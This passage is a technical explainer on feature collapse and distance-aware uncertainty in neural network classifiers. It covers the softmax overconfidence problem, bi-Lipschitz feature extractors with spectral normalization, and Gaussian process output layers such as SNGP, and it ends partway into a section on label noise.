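# Feature collapse and distance-aware uncertainty from a single neural network

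## How a network comes to treat an unfamiliar input as familiar

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, the training data, and then run it on new inputs. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a network trained only on handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe. It has no class for shoes, and its ten probabilities must still add up to one. Ideally the probabilities would be nearly equal, or a separate score would indicate that the picture is unfamiliar. Often neither happens, and the network assigns a high probability to one digit, such as 7.

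One cause is feature collapse. The network converts each input into a vector of numbers, called the input's features, before it assigns any probabilities. In feature collapse, clearly different inputs, in particular an unfamiliar one and a familiar one, get nearly the same vector. Everything the network computes from that vector, including any estimate of its own uncertainty, is then nearly the same for both.

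### Kinds of uncertainty, and their use

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use the digit network to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 carries aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more digits to train on. A picture of clothing carries epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and would shrink with more of it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, test for the difference by adding the input to the training set and retraining, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty at that point but not aleatoric uncertainty. They also hold that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful in-distribution, since there is no correct answer to how ambiguous a shoe is as a digit.

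Developers want uncertainty estimates mostly for deferral, which means passing a case to a human or a fallback system when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives cars and medical diagnosis as examples, where a novel or ambiguous input should go to an expert.

Researchers usually grade an uncertainty estimate by its AUROC. In OOD detection, this is the probability that the estimate ranks a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task is easier when the unfamiliar inputs differ clearly from the training data (far-OOD) than when they closely resemble it (near-OOD). A good AUROC on this task does not show that the estimate suits deferral. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality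 of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a method can detect OOD inputs without any reference to the classifier's performance, whereas a useful uncertainty estimate should also rise where the classifier makes more mistakes.

### How features collapse

Most classifiers split into two parts. The feature extractor, meaning all the layers before the last, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z$. The output layer holds a weight vector $w_i$ for each class $i$, multiplies it with $z$ to get a score called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

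$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i^\top z)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z)}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. Training adjusts both parts to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is computed only on training inputs and is small when the correct class has a probability near one. A feature that takes the same value in every class doesn't help to tell the classes apart and so doesn't lower the loss, which means training does not push the network to keep it in $z$. Pearce and colleagues therefore describe a deep network as a filter that removes everything except what distinguishes the classes.

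In a toy example, the inputs are points in the plane, with class A near (−2, 0) and class B near (2, 0). The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, while the second is about zero for every training point and carries no information about the label. Suppose the network learns the simplest feature that separates them, which is the first coordinate itself. The novel input (2, 50) lies about 50 units from the nearest training data, more than twelve times the gap between the classes, but its feature is 2, which is typical of class B. The softmax layer therefore assigns it to B with the usual confidence. More elaborate methods that use the same feature do no better, because the distance to the nearest training feature is about zero and the density of training features is at its highest there. The feature omits the second coordinate, so no later computation on it can recover the distance.

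Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the same effect in a trained network. They train it on two Gaussian blobs in the plane, one per class, then lay a grid of unrelated points around the blobs and mark one with a star. An unconstrained network flattens the plane to a single line, and the star, which started well away from both classes, lands on top of class data. They then train a second network with residual connections, where each layer adds its result to its own input, and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. This network roughly preserves the relative positions of the points.

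They also report the effect on photographs. The networks are trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and must then distinguish those images from SVHN, a set of house-number images. One older method, which feeds the features into a Gaussian process (an output layer whose variance grows away from the training features), scored an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained feature extractor and 0.959 with a constrained one. The unconstrained version still classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out collapse. The two versions also used different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. A second Gaussian process method reached 0.876 without the constraint, so collapse in real networks varies in degree.

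*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why a network might discard a difference as obvious as that between a photograph and a house number. The explanation applies to training sets that come from a single domain, such as X-rays. It treats an input as two independent parts: class features, which determine the label within the domain, and domain features, which mark the image as an X-ray. The paper's theorem is that if training finds the most compressed representation that still predicts the label, this representation contains no information about the domain features. Those features would help the network recognise that a holiday photo is not an X-ray, but they do not help it tell one disease from another. The paper also gives the example of Barney, the purple cartoon character, whom a model might classify as a dinosaur because colour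 was never needed to identify the dinosaurs in its training set.

The assumption of full compression is strong, and the paper concedes that real training may not reach it. A related symptom does turn up in practice: *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that supervised training on a single domain causes a severe loss of effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. (Neural collapse, the shrinking of each training class to a single point late in training, is a different phenomenon.)

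### Overconfidence in the output layer

A network can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input when its features have not collapsed. In the toy case, the input (50, 0) has a feature of 50, while every training feature lies near −2 or 2, so the feature clearly separates this input from the training data. Suppose the output layer sets the log-odds of class B at twice the feature. A typical member of B then has log-odds of 4 and a probability of 0.982. The unfamiliar input has log-odds of 100, and its probability is within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of 1.

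The softmax layer responds to how far the features lie from the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, and not to distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the resulting overconfidence is general among networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function $Vx + a$. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside one unbounded region, where the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. Unless two rows of $V$ are identical, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, the gap between the top logit and the rest then grows in proportion to $\alpha$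 for almost every $x$, and the softmax confidence tends to one.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the logits by a constant, does not catch these inputs. Rejecting low-confidence cases does not catch them either, because the network's confidence is high. The fault is specific to the form of the output, and Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on training points, returns to nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. However, the theorem about ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

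Less extreme losses also happen at the output. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small learned weights damp features that would have helped distinguish known classes from unknown ones. Their detector does better when it uses the features from both before and after this damping.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) separates the two faults by comparing four networks. The data are the "two moons", two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class, plus a cluster of out-of-distribution (OOD) points that the networks never train on. The networks differ in whether their hidden layers have spectral normalization and whether their output layer is the usual dense layer or a Gaussian process.

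| Network | Hidden layers | Output layer | Result on two moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | Ordinary | Dense | Familiar and OOD points lie close together in feature space; high confidence far from the data |
| DNN-SN | Spectral normalization | Dense | Better features, but still high confidence far from the data |
| DNN-GP | Ordinary | Gaussian process | Output layer responds to distance, but collapsed features leave high confidence, especially near the OOD cluster |
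| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process | Low confidence away from the data |

Neither repair was enough alone. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, where straight-line distance is an obvious measure of unfamiliarity, as it is not in the space of images.

### Which fault does the damage

Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence detects OOD inputs on common image benchmarks with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that an unfamiliar image seldom contains the patterns that the network's filters respond to, so its features tend to be small or to occur in unusual combinations. Both tend to lower softmax confidence. From their diagnostic experiments, they attribute more of the missed detections to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features than to overconfident extrapolation.

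Those benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, and unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when there are more. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, trained networks on it, and tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. But it took arbitrary values for the clothing, so no threshold could separate the ambiguous digits from the clothing. In two older architectures, the feature densities of digits and clothing also overlapped, another case of feature collapse.

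Results from Yang and colleagues roughly separate the two faults. They fine-tuned a standard image network on one domain at a time and tested it on digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They measured the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For colon pathology, softmax confidence gave 53.0%, so a laboratory that used it to decide when to defer would send more than half of its ordinary images to a pathologist. Nearest-neighbour distance in the same network's features lowered this to 13.2%, so the features had kept much of the needed information and the output layer did not use it. The same distance in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that they did not fine-tune, gave 0.0%.

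For food photographs the three figures were 63.7%, 62.7% and 0.6%. Changing the score gained almost nothing, which suggests that the features were the main problem. A different distance on the same features, which accounts for their spread and correlations, gave 52.1%, so the split between the two faults depends somewhat on the score used. It still seems clear that either fault can dominate, depending on the dataset, and that a remedy for only one will sometimes fail.

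### Three responses

One response, used by Van Amersfoort et al. and Liu et al., is to constrain the feature extractor during training so that inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart. In the toy case, this rules out using the first coordinate as the only feature, because (2, 0) and (2, 50) would share a value. Someone must then decide which distances to preserve, because 50 units along the second coordinate might be only a change in lighting.

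Mukhoti and colleagues favour a simpler estimate. They keep the softmax layer and, after training, fit a density to the features with one Gaussian per class. An input in a low-density region counts as unfamiliar. This method identifies (50, 0) as unfamiliar, but it misses (2, 50) unless the features retain some information about the second coordinate, so they keep spectral normalization during training.

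The remaining option is to rely on disagreement between several networks that start from different random weights, a deep ensemble. In the toy case, the training points barely affect the weight for the second coordinate, so it stays close to its random starting value. At (2, 50), that leftover weight pushes one network's score sharply up and another's sharply down, and this disagreement shows that the point is unfamiliar. But with the usual penalty on large weights and long enough training, the leftover weight shrinks towards zero in every network, and they all predict class B. Liu and colleagues found a similar result on the two moons, where an ensemble of ten networks was uncertain near the decision boundary and confident about OOD points far from it.

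## The case for making a network preserve distances

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest argument for constraining the feature extractor. Liu and colleagues expanded the argument in their 2022 paper, which includes the two-moons comparison. They begin by using decision theory to ask what a classifier should predict for an input if its training data hold no information about it. Their answer depends on how likely the input is to belong to the training domain, the part of the input space that the training data come from. They argue that a network can judge this only if its features preserve the distances between inputs, and they propose a way to get such features that takes little computation.

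### The minimax argument

Training examples show how labels depend on inputs only within the training domain. Outside it, the true label probabilities could be anything.

Liu and colleagues compare predictions using strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses with a unique minimum at the true probabilities. Two examples are cross-entropy (log loss) and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Liu and colleagues reject expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because a useless model can score perfectly on it. If ten digits are equally common, a model that ignores the picture and gives each digit a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, so its calibration is perfect.

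Even with infinite training data, a model could not minimize such a loss outside the domain. The authors therefore minimize the worst-case loss in a game where the model chooses its predictions and an opponent, called nature, chooses the true label probabilities. Nature must match the training data inside the domain but can choose any probabilities outside it.

On inputs outside the training domain, a model can minimize its worst-case log loss by giving every class the same probability. Log loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label. Suppose a digit network gives 0.982 to one class and 0.002 to each of the other nine. If the true label is one of those nine, the loss is about 6.2. If the network gives every class 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 whatever the true label is. Any other prediction gives some class less than 0.1, so the loss is higher if that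 class is the true label. Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction also has the lowest worst-case loss for the Bregman scores, a broad family of losses that includes log loss and the Brier score.

For $K$ classes, the complete solution is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data and $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain. If the digit network's learned prediction is 0.982 for a 7 and $q(x)$ is 0.1, the best output for a 7 is about 0.19.

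The uniform prediction is conservative, as the authors acknowledge. It assumes that the classes are all distinct in meaning and that the truth is always as far from the prediction as possible. A pickup truck may be unlike the trucks a network was trained on, but "truck" is still a better answer for it than a uniform spread. The argument also assumes that every input has a label on the list. When a digit network receives an image of a shoe, none of its labels is correct, so the uniform output can only serve as a refusal to guess.

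In a two-class problem, the solution gives the same output, (0.5, 0.5), for an ambiguous familiar input and a completely unfamiliar one. If a system should treat the two cases differently, for instance by deferring them to different experts, it needs $q(x)$ as a separate number.

### From domain probability to distance

Liu and colleagues prove that the best prediction depends on $q(x)$, which they take as known. This does not prove their claim that distance awareness is a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty, because distance from the training data is only one way to estimate $q(x)$. Density is another, and sometimes a better one. For example, a point half a unit from its nearest training point is unusual where training points lie 0.01 apart, but ordinary where they lie a unit apart.

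Feature collapse defeats any estimate of $q(x)$ that relies on the features, whether it uses distance or density. Developers seldom know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they cannot train the network to keep those particular inputs apart. Preserving distances in general keeps apart all inputs that start far apart, and it needs no examples of unfamiliar ones. This seems the best reason to preserve distances, and it holds even if doing so is not strictly necessary.

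The formal definition also needs a repair. A model is distance aware, according to Liu and colleagues, if some summary $u(x)$ of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the training domain, $v$ is a monotonic function and $d$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training data. The 2020 version uses the average squared distance. Take the toy case from the previous section, with half the training points at (−2, 0) and half at (2, 0). At the empty midpoint (0, 0), the average squared distance is 4. At either cluster it is the average of 0 and 16, which is 8. The 2020 definition thus places the midpoint closer to the training data than the training points themselves. With unsquared distances, the midpoint and both clusters tie at 2.

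The distance to the nearest training point is 2 at the midpoint and 0 at the clusters, as intended. The paper's example model, a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, behaves similarly. With one noise-free training point per cluster and a length scale of 1, its variance is 0 at the clusters and about 0.96 at the midpoint. The error is therefore in the formula and does not affect the method.

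In their 2022 discussion, the authors recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find ambiguous inputs when all test data come from the training distribution. They recommend distance from the training data for safety-critical uses where inputs may shift away from that distribution.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

As the two-moons comparison showed, a distance-aware output layer is not enough on its own. Distances between features must also reflect distances between inputs, which Liu and colleagues express as a bi-Lipschitz condition on the feature extractor $h$. For every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

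$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

with fixed constants $0 < L_1 < L_2$. Here $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the two inputs. Ideally it would measure difference in meaning, but the methods below control the plain Euclidean distance, which for photographs means distance between pixel values.

The lower bound guarantees sensitivity, so inputs that are far apart cannot have nearly the same features. In the toy case, an extractor that returns $(x_1, 0.1x_2)$ satisfies this bound with $L_1 = 0.1$, and the features of the points (2, 0) and (2, 50) are a distance of 5 apart. The upper bound guarantees smoothness, so a small change to an input, such as faint noise in a photograph, cannot move its features far. Without this bound, a slightly noisy but familiar picture could land far from all the training features and count as unfamiliar.

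The condition guarantees less about the order of distances as the ratio $L_2/L_1$ grows. Suppose one input lies at a distance $R$ from its nearest training point and another at a smaller distance $r$. The features of the first lie at least $L_1R$ from every training feature, and those of the second lie at most $L_2r$ from some training feature. The condition guarantees that the order is preserved only if $L_1R > L_2r$, or equivalently $R/r > L_2/L_1$. With a ratio of 10, one input must be more than ten times as far from the training data as another to guarantee that its features are also farther from the training features.

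### The residual-block result

A lower bound is harder to impose than an upper one. Shrinking a layer's weights limits how much the layer can stretch distances, but it does nothing to stop the layer from mapping everything to zero. Residual networks offer a way around this, because each of their blocks has the form

$$f(x) = x + g(x)$$

Suppose $g$ shrinks all distances at least by a factor $a$ below 1, so that $\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le a\lVert x - x' \rVert$. The difference between two outputs is $(x - x') + (g(x) - g(x'))$. The second term has at most $a$ times the length of the first, so it can lengthen the sum by at most that much if the two point the same way, and shorten it by at most that much if they point in opposite ways. By the triangle inequality,

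$$(1-a)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+a)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

An upper bound on $g$ is enough to bound $f$ from both sides, because the block adds $g$ to its unchanged input and $g$ varies too little to cancel the differences between inputs. For a chain of $n$ blocks the factors multiply, giving $L_1 = (1-a)^n$ and $L_2 = (1+a)^n$. Liu and colleagues state the result for $a$ up to and including 1, but at $a = 1$ the lower bound is zero and no longer guarantees against collapse.

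The bounds loosen quickly with depth. For ten blocks:

| $a$ | Lower bound $L_1$ | Upper bound $L_2$ | Ratio $L_2/L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

At $a = 0.5$, a network can meet the condition and still effectively collapse. If every block in the toy case uses $g(x) = (0.5x_1, -0.5x_2)$, each block multiplies the useful first coordinate by 1.5 and the useless second one by 0.5. After ten blocks, the gap of 4 between the classes has grown to about 231, while the distance of 50 between (2, 0) and (2, 50) has shrunk to about 0.05. The novel point's distance from the training data has fallen from more than 12 times the gap between the classes to about 0.0002 times that gap.

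A trained network may stay far from these worst cases, but ordinary training does push it toward them. Liu et al. (2022) point out that cross-entropy rewards large logits, so the network stretches its features along the few directions that separate the classes. A small $a$ limits this distortion, but it also keeps each block close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, so the network can compute little that is useful.

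The result also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but most image networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers.

### Spectral normalization

The remaining task is to keep $g$ weak during training. In the simplest block, $g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, $b$ is a bias and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Adding $b$ doesn't change distances, and ReLU never increases them. So $g$ stretches distances by at most the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm.

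Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so the algorithm estimates it by power iteration. The idea is that repeated multiplication by $W$ and its transpose turns almost any vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For each weight matrix, the algorithm stores a vector $u$ of length 1 and proceeds as follows at every training step:

1. Multiply $u$ by the transpose of $W$, and rescale the result to length 1. Call it $v$.
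2. Multiply $v$ by $W$. The length of the result is the estimate $\hat\lambda$ of the spectral norm. Rescale the result to length 1 and store it as the new $u$.
3. If $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen bound $c$, replace $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$. Otherwise leave $W$ unchanged.

If a matrix stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, $u$ starts halfway between the two axes, and $c = 0.95$, then the first estimate of the spectral norm is 2.86. Multiplying the matrix by $c$ divided by this estimate brings the norm to 0.995, slightly above the bound, because power iteration can only underestimate. If the weights did not change, the next step would bring the norm to 0.951. Training changes the weights only a little between steps, so the stored vector stays nearly right, and Liu and colleagues find one iteration per step sufficient.

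The residual-block result requires $c$ to be below 1. For dense layers, the authors recommend a value between 0.95 and 1. For convolutional layers, such a value would hurt accuracy, so they set $c = 6$ in their image networks. At 6, the lower bound $1 - a$ would be negative and so would guarantee nothing. They explain that the usual algorithm controls the true norm of a convolution only imprecisely, and that other parts of the network, such as batch normalization, rescale the layers in ways that are hard to predict. They advise searching for the smallest $c$ that doesn't reduce accuracy.

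Their other experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions either, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that any of these networks preserves distances. The network for DNA sequences has no residual connections and uses $c = 10$. In the language model BERT, they normalize a single dense layer and leave the Transformer layers alone, arguing that pretraining already preserves distances well enough.

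In 2020, Liu and colleagues presented spectral normalization as a way to make the feature extractor preserve distances. In their 2022 paper, they say it does so only approximately, and that strict preservation is impossible in most networks and probably undesirable, since a classifier has to discard some information to generalize. They now argue for a balance, in which the network may still discard much of its input but the bound prevents the most extreme distortions.

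In this form, the case rests more on spectral normalization being fast and widely applicable than on proof. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) and pretraining can also teach a network which differences matter, and may do so more accurately. But augmentation requires someone to know which changes are harmless, and it mainly shapes the features near the training data. Pretraining requires a large outside dataset. Spectral normalization needs neither, and it constrains the network everywhere. It is also fast. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, a network with spectral normalization took 5.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten. On the DNA task, where good augmentations are hard to find, adding it to an ordinary network raised the AUROC for detecting newly discovered classes of bacteria only slightly, from 0.640 to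 0.658, and the detector remained weak.

### Other ways to impose the condition

A two-sided gradient penalty adds a term to the loss, such as $(\lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert - 1)^2$, instead of constraining the weights directly. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and the term penalizes output changes that are too small or too large. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), an earlier single-network method, uses this kind of penalty.

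The penalty is simple, but it encourages the network to preserve distances without guaranteeing that it will. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, note that the trained network may still fail to be bi-Lipschitz, and that no theoretical bound on its constants exists. If $f$ returns a single number, the penalty can be zero even when $f$ collapses distinct inputs. The toy feature $f(x) = x_1$ ignores the second coordinate, but its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero.

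Liu and colleagues add that in a residual block the penalty can push $g$ towards zero and leave only the identity map. In their 2020 experiments, DUQ classified 78.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network and 79.9% for their own method. DUQ also has a different output layer, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

Reversible networks instead make it possible to reconstruct the input from the features. The invertible residual network, which Jens Behrmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, strictly enforces the condition from the residual-block result that every $g$ has a constant below 1, and its features keep all the dimensions of the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its features need 3,072 numbers as well. Because the network is reversible, two different inputs can't have identical features, but their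 features can still be extremely close. Ten blocks with $a = 0.9$ are reversible and may shrink a distance by a factor of 10¹⁰.

This kind of reversibility also restricts what a network can compute. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi mention that an invertible residual network cannot represent the function $y = -x$. In one dimension, this is because every block has a slope of at least $1 - a$, which is positive, so a chain of blocks always computes an increasing function.

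Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's method sets both constants directly for the whole network, without bounding individual layers. It starts from a neural network $G$ that is convex in its input, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Adding a quadratic term gives $F(y) = G(y) + \lVert y \rVert^2/(2\beta)$, which curves upwards at a rate of at least $1/\beta$. For an input $x$, the method searches for the $y$ that maximizes $\langle y, x \rangle - F(y)$, where $\langle y, x \rangle$ is the inner product, and returns $y + \alpha x$.

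In one dimension, the maximum lies where the slope of $F$ equals $x$. The slope rises by at least $1/\beta$ for every unit of $y$, so when $x$ increases by one unit, $y$ increases by at most $\beta$ and never decreases. Adding $\alpha x$ raises both limits by $\alpha$, so the output changes by between $\alpha$ and $\alpha + \beta$ per unit of input. The same bounds provably hold in any number of dimensions. To set them, a developer only has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however complicated $G$ is.

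The bounds are also tight. One test used a function that jumps by 1 at zero, so the best fit is as steep as the bound allows. With an upper bound of 50, a network with spectral normalization reached only 32.5% of the permitted steepness, while the proposed network reached 99.9%. Bounding each layer separately leaves the whole network well below the limit because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction as far as they can.

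The method requires a search inside every forward pass. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi estimate that, with an efficient way of computing gradients, it takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary network. The basic version can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes even a 90-degree rotation of the plane. A variant that constrains only some of the inputs eases both limitations but loses the guarantee for the other inputs.

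They also tested the method on uncertainty, by replacing DUQ's gradient penalty with their network. Trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DUQ distinguished the clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.862 and from letters in unusual fonts with 0.900. The new version reached 0.896 and 0.964, and its accuracy on clothing rose from 88.9% to 89.9%. But this experiment used $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the prescribed lower bound, which is supposed to prevent feature collapse. The improvement therefore supports controlling the network's smoothness, and perhaps the new architecture in general, more than guaranteeing a minimum distance between features.

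## Gaussian process output layers: SNGP and DUE

Keeping features apart does not by itself make uncertainty distance-aware, so two single-network methods also replace the softmax layer with a Gaussian process (GP), whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. Liu and colleagues developed SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which did best in the two-moons comparison, and van Amersfoort and colleagues developed DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation). Both put the GP on top of a residual network with spectral normalization. An exact GP is too slow for large datasets, so each method approximates it. These approximations can behave differently far from the data.

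### How a Gaussian process returns to its prior

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Before training, its value at any single input has a mean of zero and a fixed variance. This starting distribution is the prior. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the feature vectors $h$ and $h'$:

$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - h' \rVert^2\right)$$

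The correlation is 1 for identical features and falls towards zero with distance, so a training example carries a lot of information about nearby inputs and almost none about distant ones. Suppose a GP with a prior variance of 1 has a single training example, with a value of 4 and no noise. At a distance where the correlation is $k$, the predicted mean is $4k$ and the variance is $1 - k^2$:

| Distance from the training example | Correlation | Mean | Variance |
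|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.43 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.9999 |

Three units away, the prediction is almost back at the prior. In the earlier toy case, a softmax layer gave the input (50, 0) log-odds of 100. That input's feature is 48 units from the nearest training feature, so a GP with this kernel would give it log-odds of about zero, or a probability of about 0.5.

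With $N$ training examples, let $k_*$ be the vector of correlations between a new input and each example, $K$ the matrix of correlations among the examples, $y$ their values and $s^2$ the noise variance. Then

$$m = k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v = 1 - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Far from all the data, every entry of $k_*$ is near zero, so the mean $m$ goes to zero and the variance $v$ to 1. But inverting $K$ takes time proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. The formulas also apply only to numerical values with Gaussian noise, not to class labels.

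### SNGP's output layer

SNGP avoids the large matrix by using random Fourier features, which turn the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of weights. The layer converts the hidden vector $h$ into $D$ new numbers:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

The algorithm draws the entries of $W$ from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, then keeps both fixed throughout training. The kernel amplitude $\sigma^2$ sets the prior variance.

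These random numbers approximate the kernel because of a trigonometric identity. The inner product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ is an average of $D$ terms of the form $2\sigma^2\cos(w^\top h + b)\cos(w^\top h' + b)$, and each term equals $\sigma^2\left[\cos(w^\top(h-h')) + \cos(w^\top(h+h') + 2b)\right]$. The first cosine averages to about $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$ because the entries of $w$ are normal, and the second averages to about zero because the shift $b$ is random. The inner product is therefore close to $\sigma^2 k(h,h')$, and more features make it closer.

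A linear layer then computes the logit $\phi(h)^\top\beta$. Its weights $\beta$ are the only trainable part of the output layer and have a normal prior, here with variance 1. Training fits $\beta$ and the feature extractor together by ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large $\beta$.

Training returns only a single best estimate $\hat\beta$, so SNGP uses the Laplace approximation to work out how uncertain these weights are. It replaces their true posterior distribution with a Gaussian centred on $\hat\beta$, whose covariance $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. For two classes,

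$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its vector of random features. Each example adds one term, so the whole procedure adds little to normal training:

1. Train the network as usual, with spectral normalization at every step.
2. During the final pass through the data, add up the terms of $\Sigma^{-1}$ batch by batch.
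3. Invert the resulting $D \times D$ matrix once and store $\Sigma$.
4. For a new input, run the network once to get $\phi$, then compute the logit $m = \phi^\top\hat\beta$ and its variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$.

Strictly, the feature extractor should stay fixed during step 2, because changing it would make the sum mix features from different versions of the network. Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference, probably because the features have settled by then. The size of the matrix depends on $D$, not on the number of training examples.

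### From variance to probability

The model now has a range of plausible logits for each input. Its predicted probability should be the average of the sigmoid function (the two-class softmax) over this range. SNGP can estimate the average by drawing random logits, which requires no further passes through the network, or use a shortcut called the mean-field approximation:

$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

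The factor $\pi/8$ comes from approximating the sigmoid with a normal cumulative distribution function, rescaled to match the sigmoid's slope at zero. The average of this rescaled function over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Liu and colleagues found that random draws and the shortcut performed similarly, and used the shortcut in their experiments.

A logit of 4 with a variance of 0 gives a probability of 0.98. With a variance of 20, the divisor is about 2.98, so the logit shrinks to 1.34 and the probability to 0.79. Even a variance of 100 leaves the probability at 0.65. The correction never changes which of the two classes is more likely, and it cannot return the prediction to 0.5 on its own. The prediction reaches 0.5 only if the logit itself also goes to zero, as it does in an exact GP.

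The variance also stays below roughly the kernel amplitude $\sigma^2$, so a variance of 20 requires an amplitude of at least about 20. Liu et al. recommend choosing $\sigma$ by minimizing the log loss on a small held-out set of familiar data. How far the probabilities fall on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on a constant fitted to familiar ones. They report that the choice of $\sigma$ had little effect on OOD detection, probably because multiplying every variance by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. The choice matters more for a system that acts on the probabilities themselves.

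### Adding label noise: HetSNGP

A probability of 0.79 can also come from an ambiguous but familiar input with a logit of 1.34 and no variance. SNGP's variance covers only uncertainty about the weights $\beta$. SNGP has no separate term for label noise, such as the errors of annotators who often confuse two breeds of dog but rarely confuse a dog with a truck.
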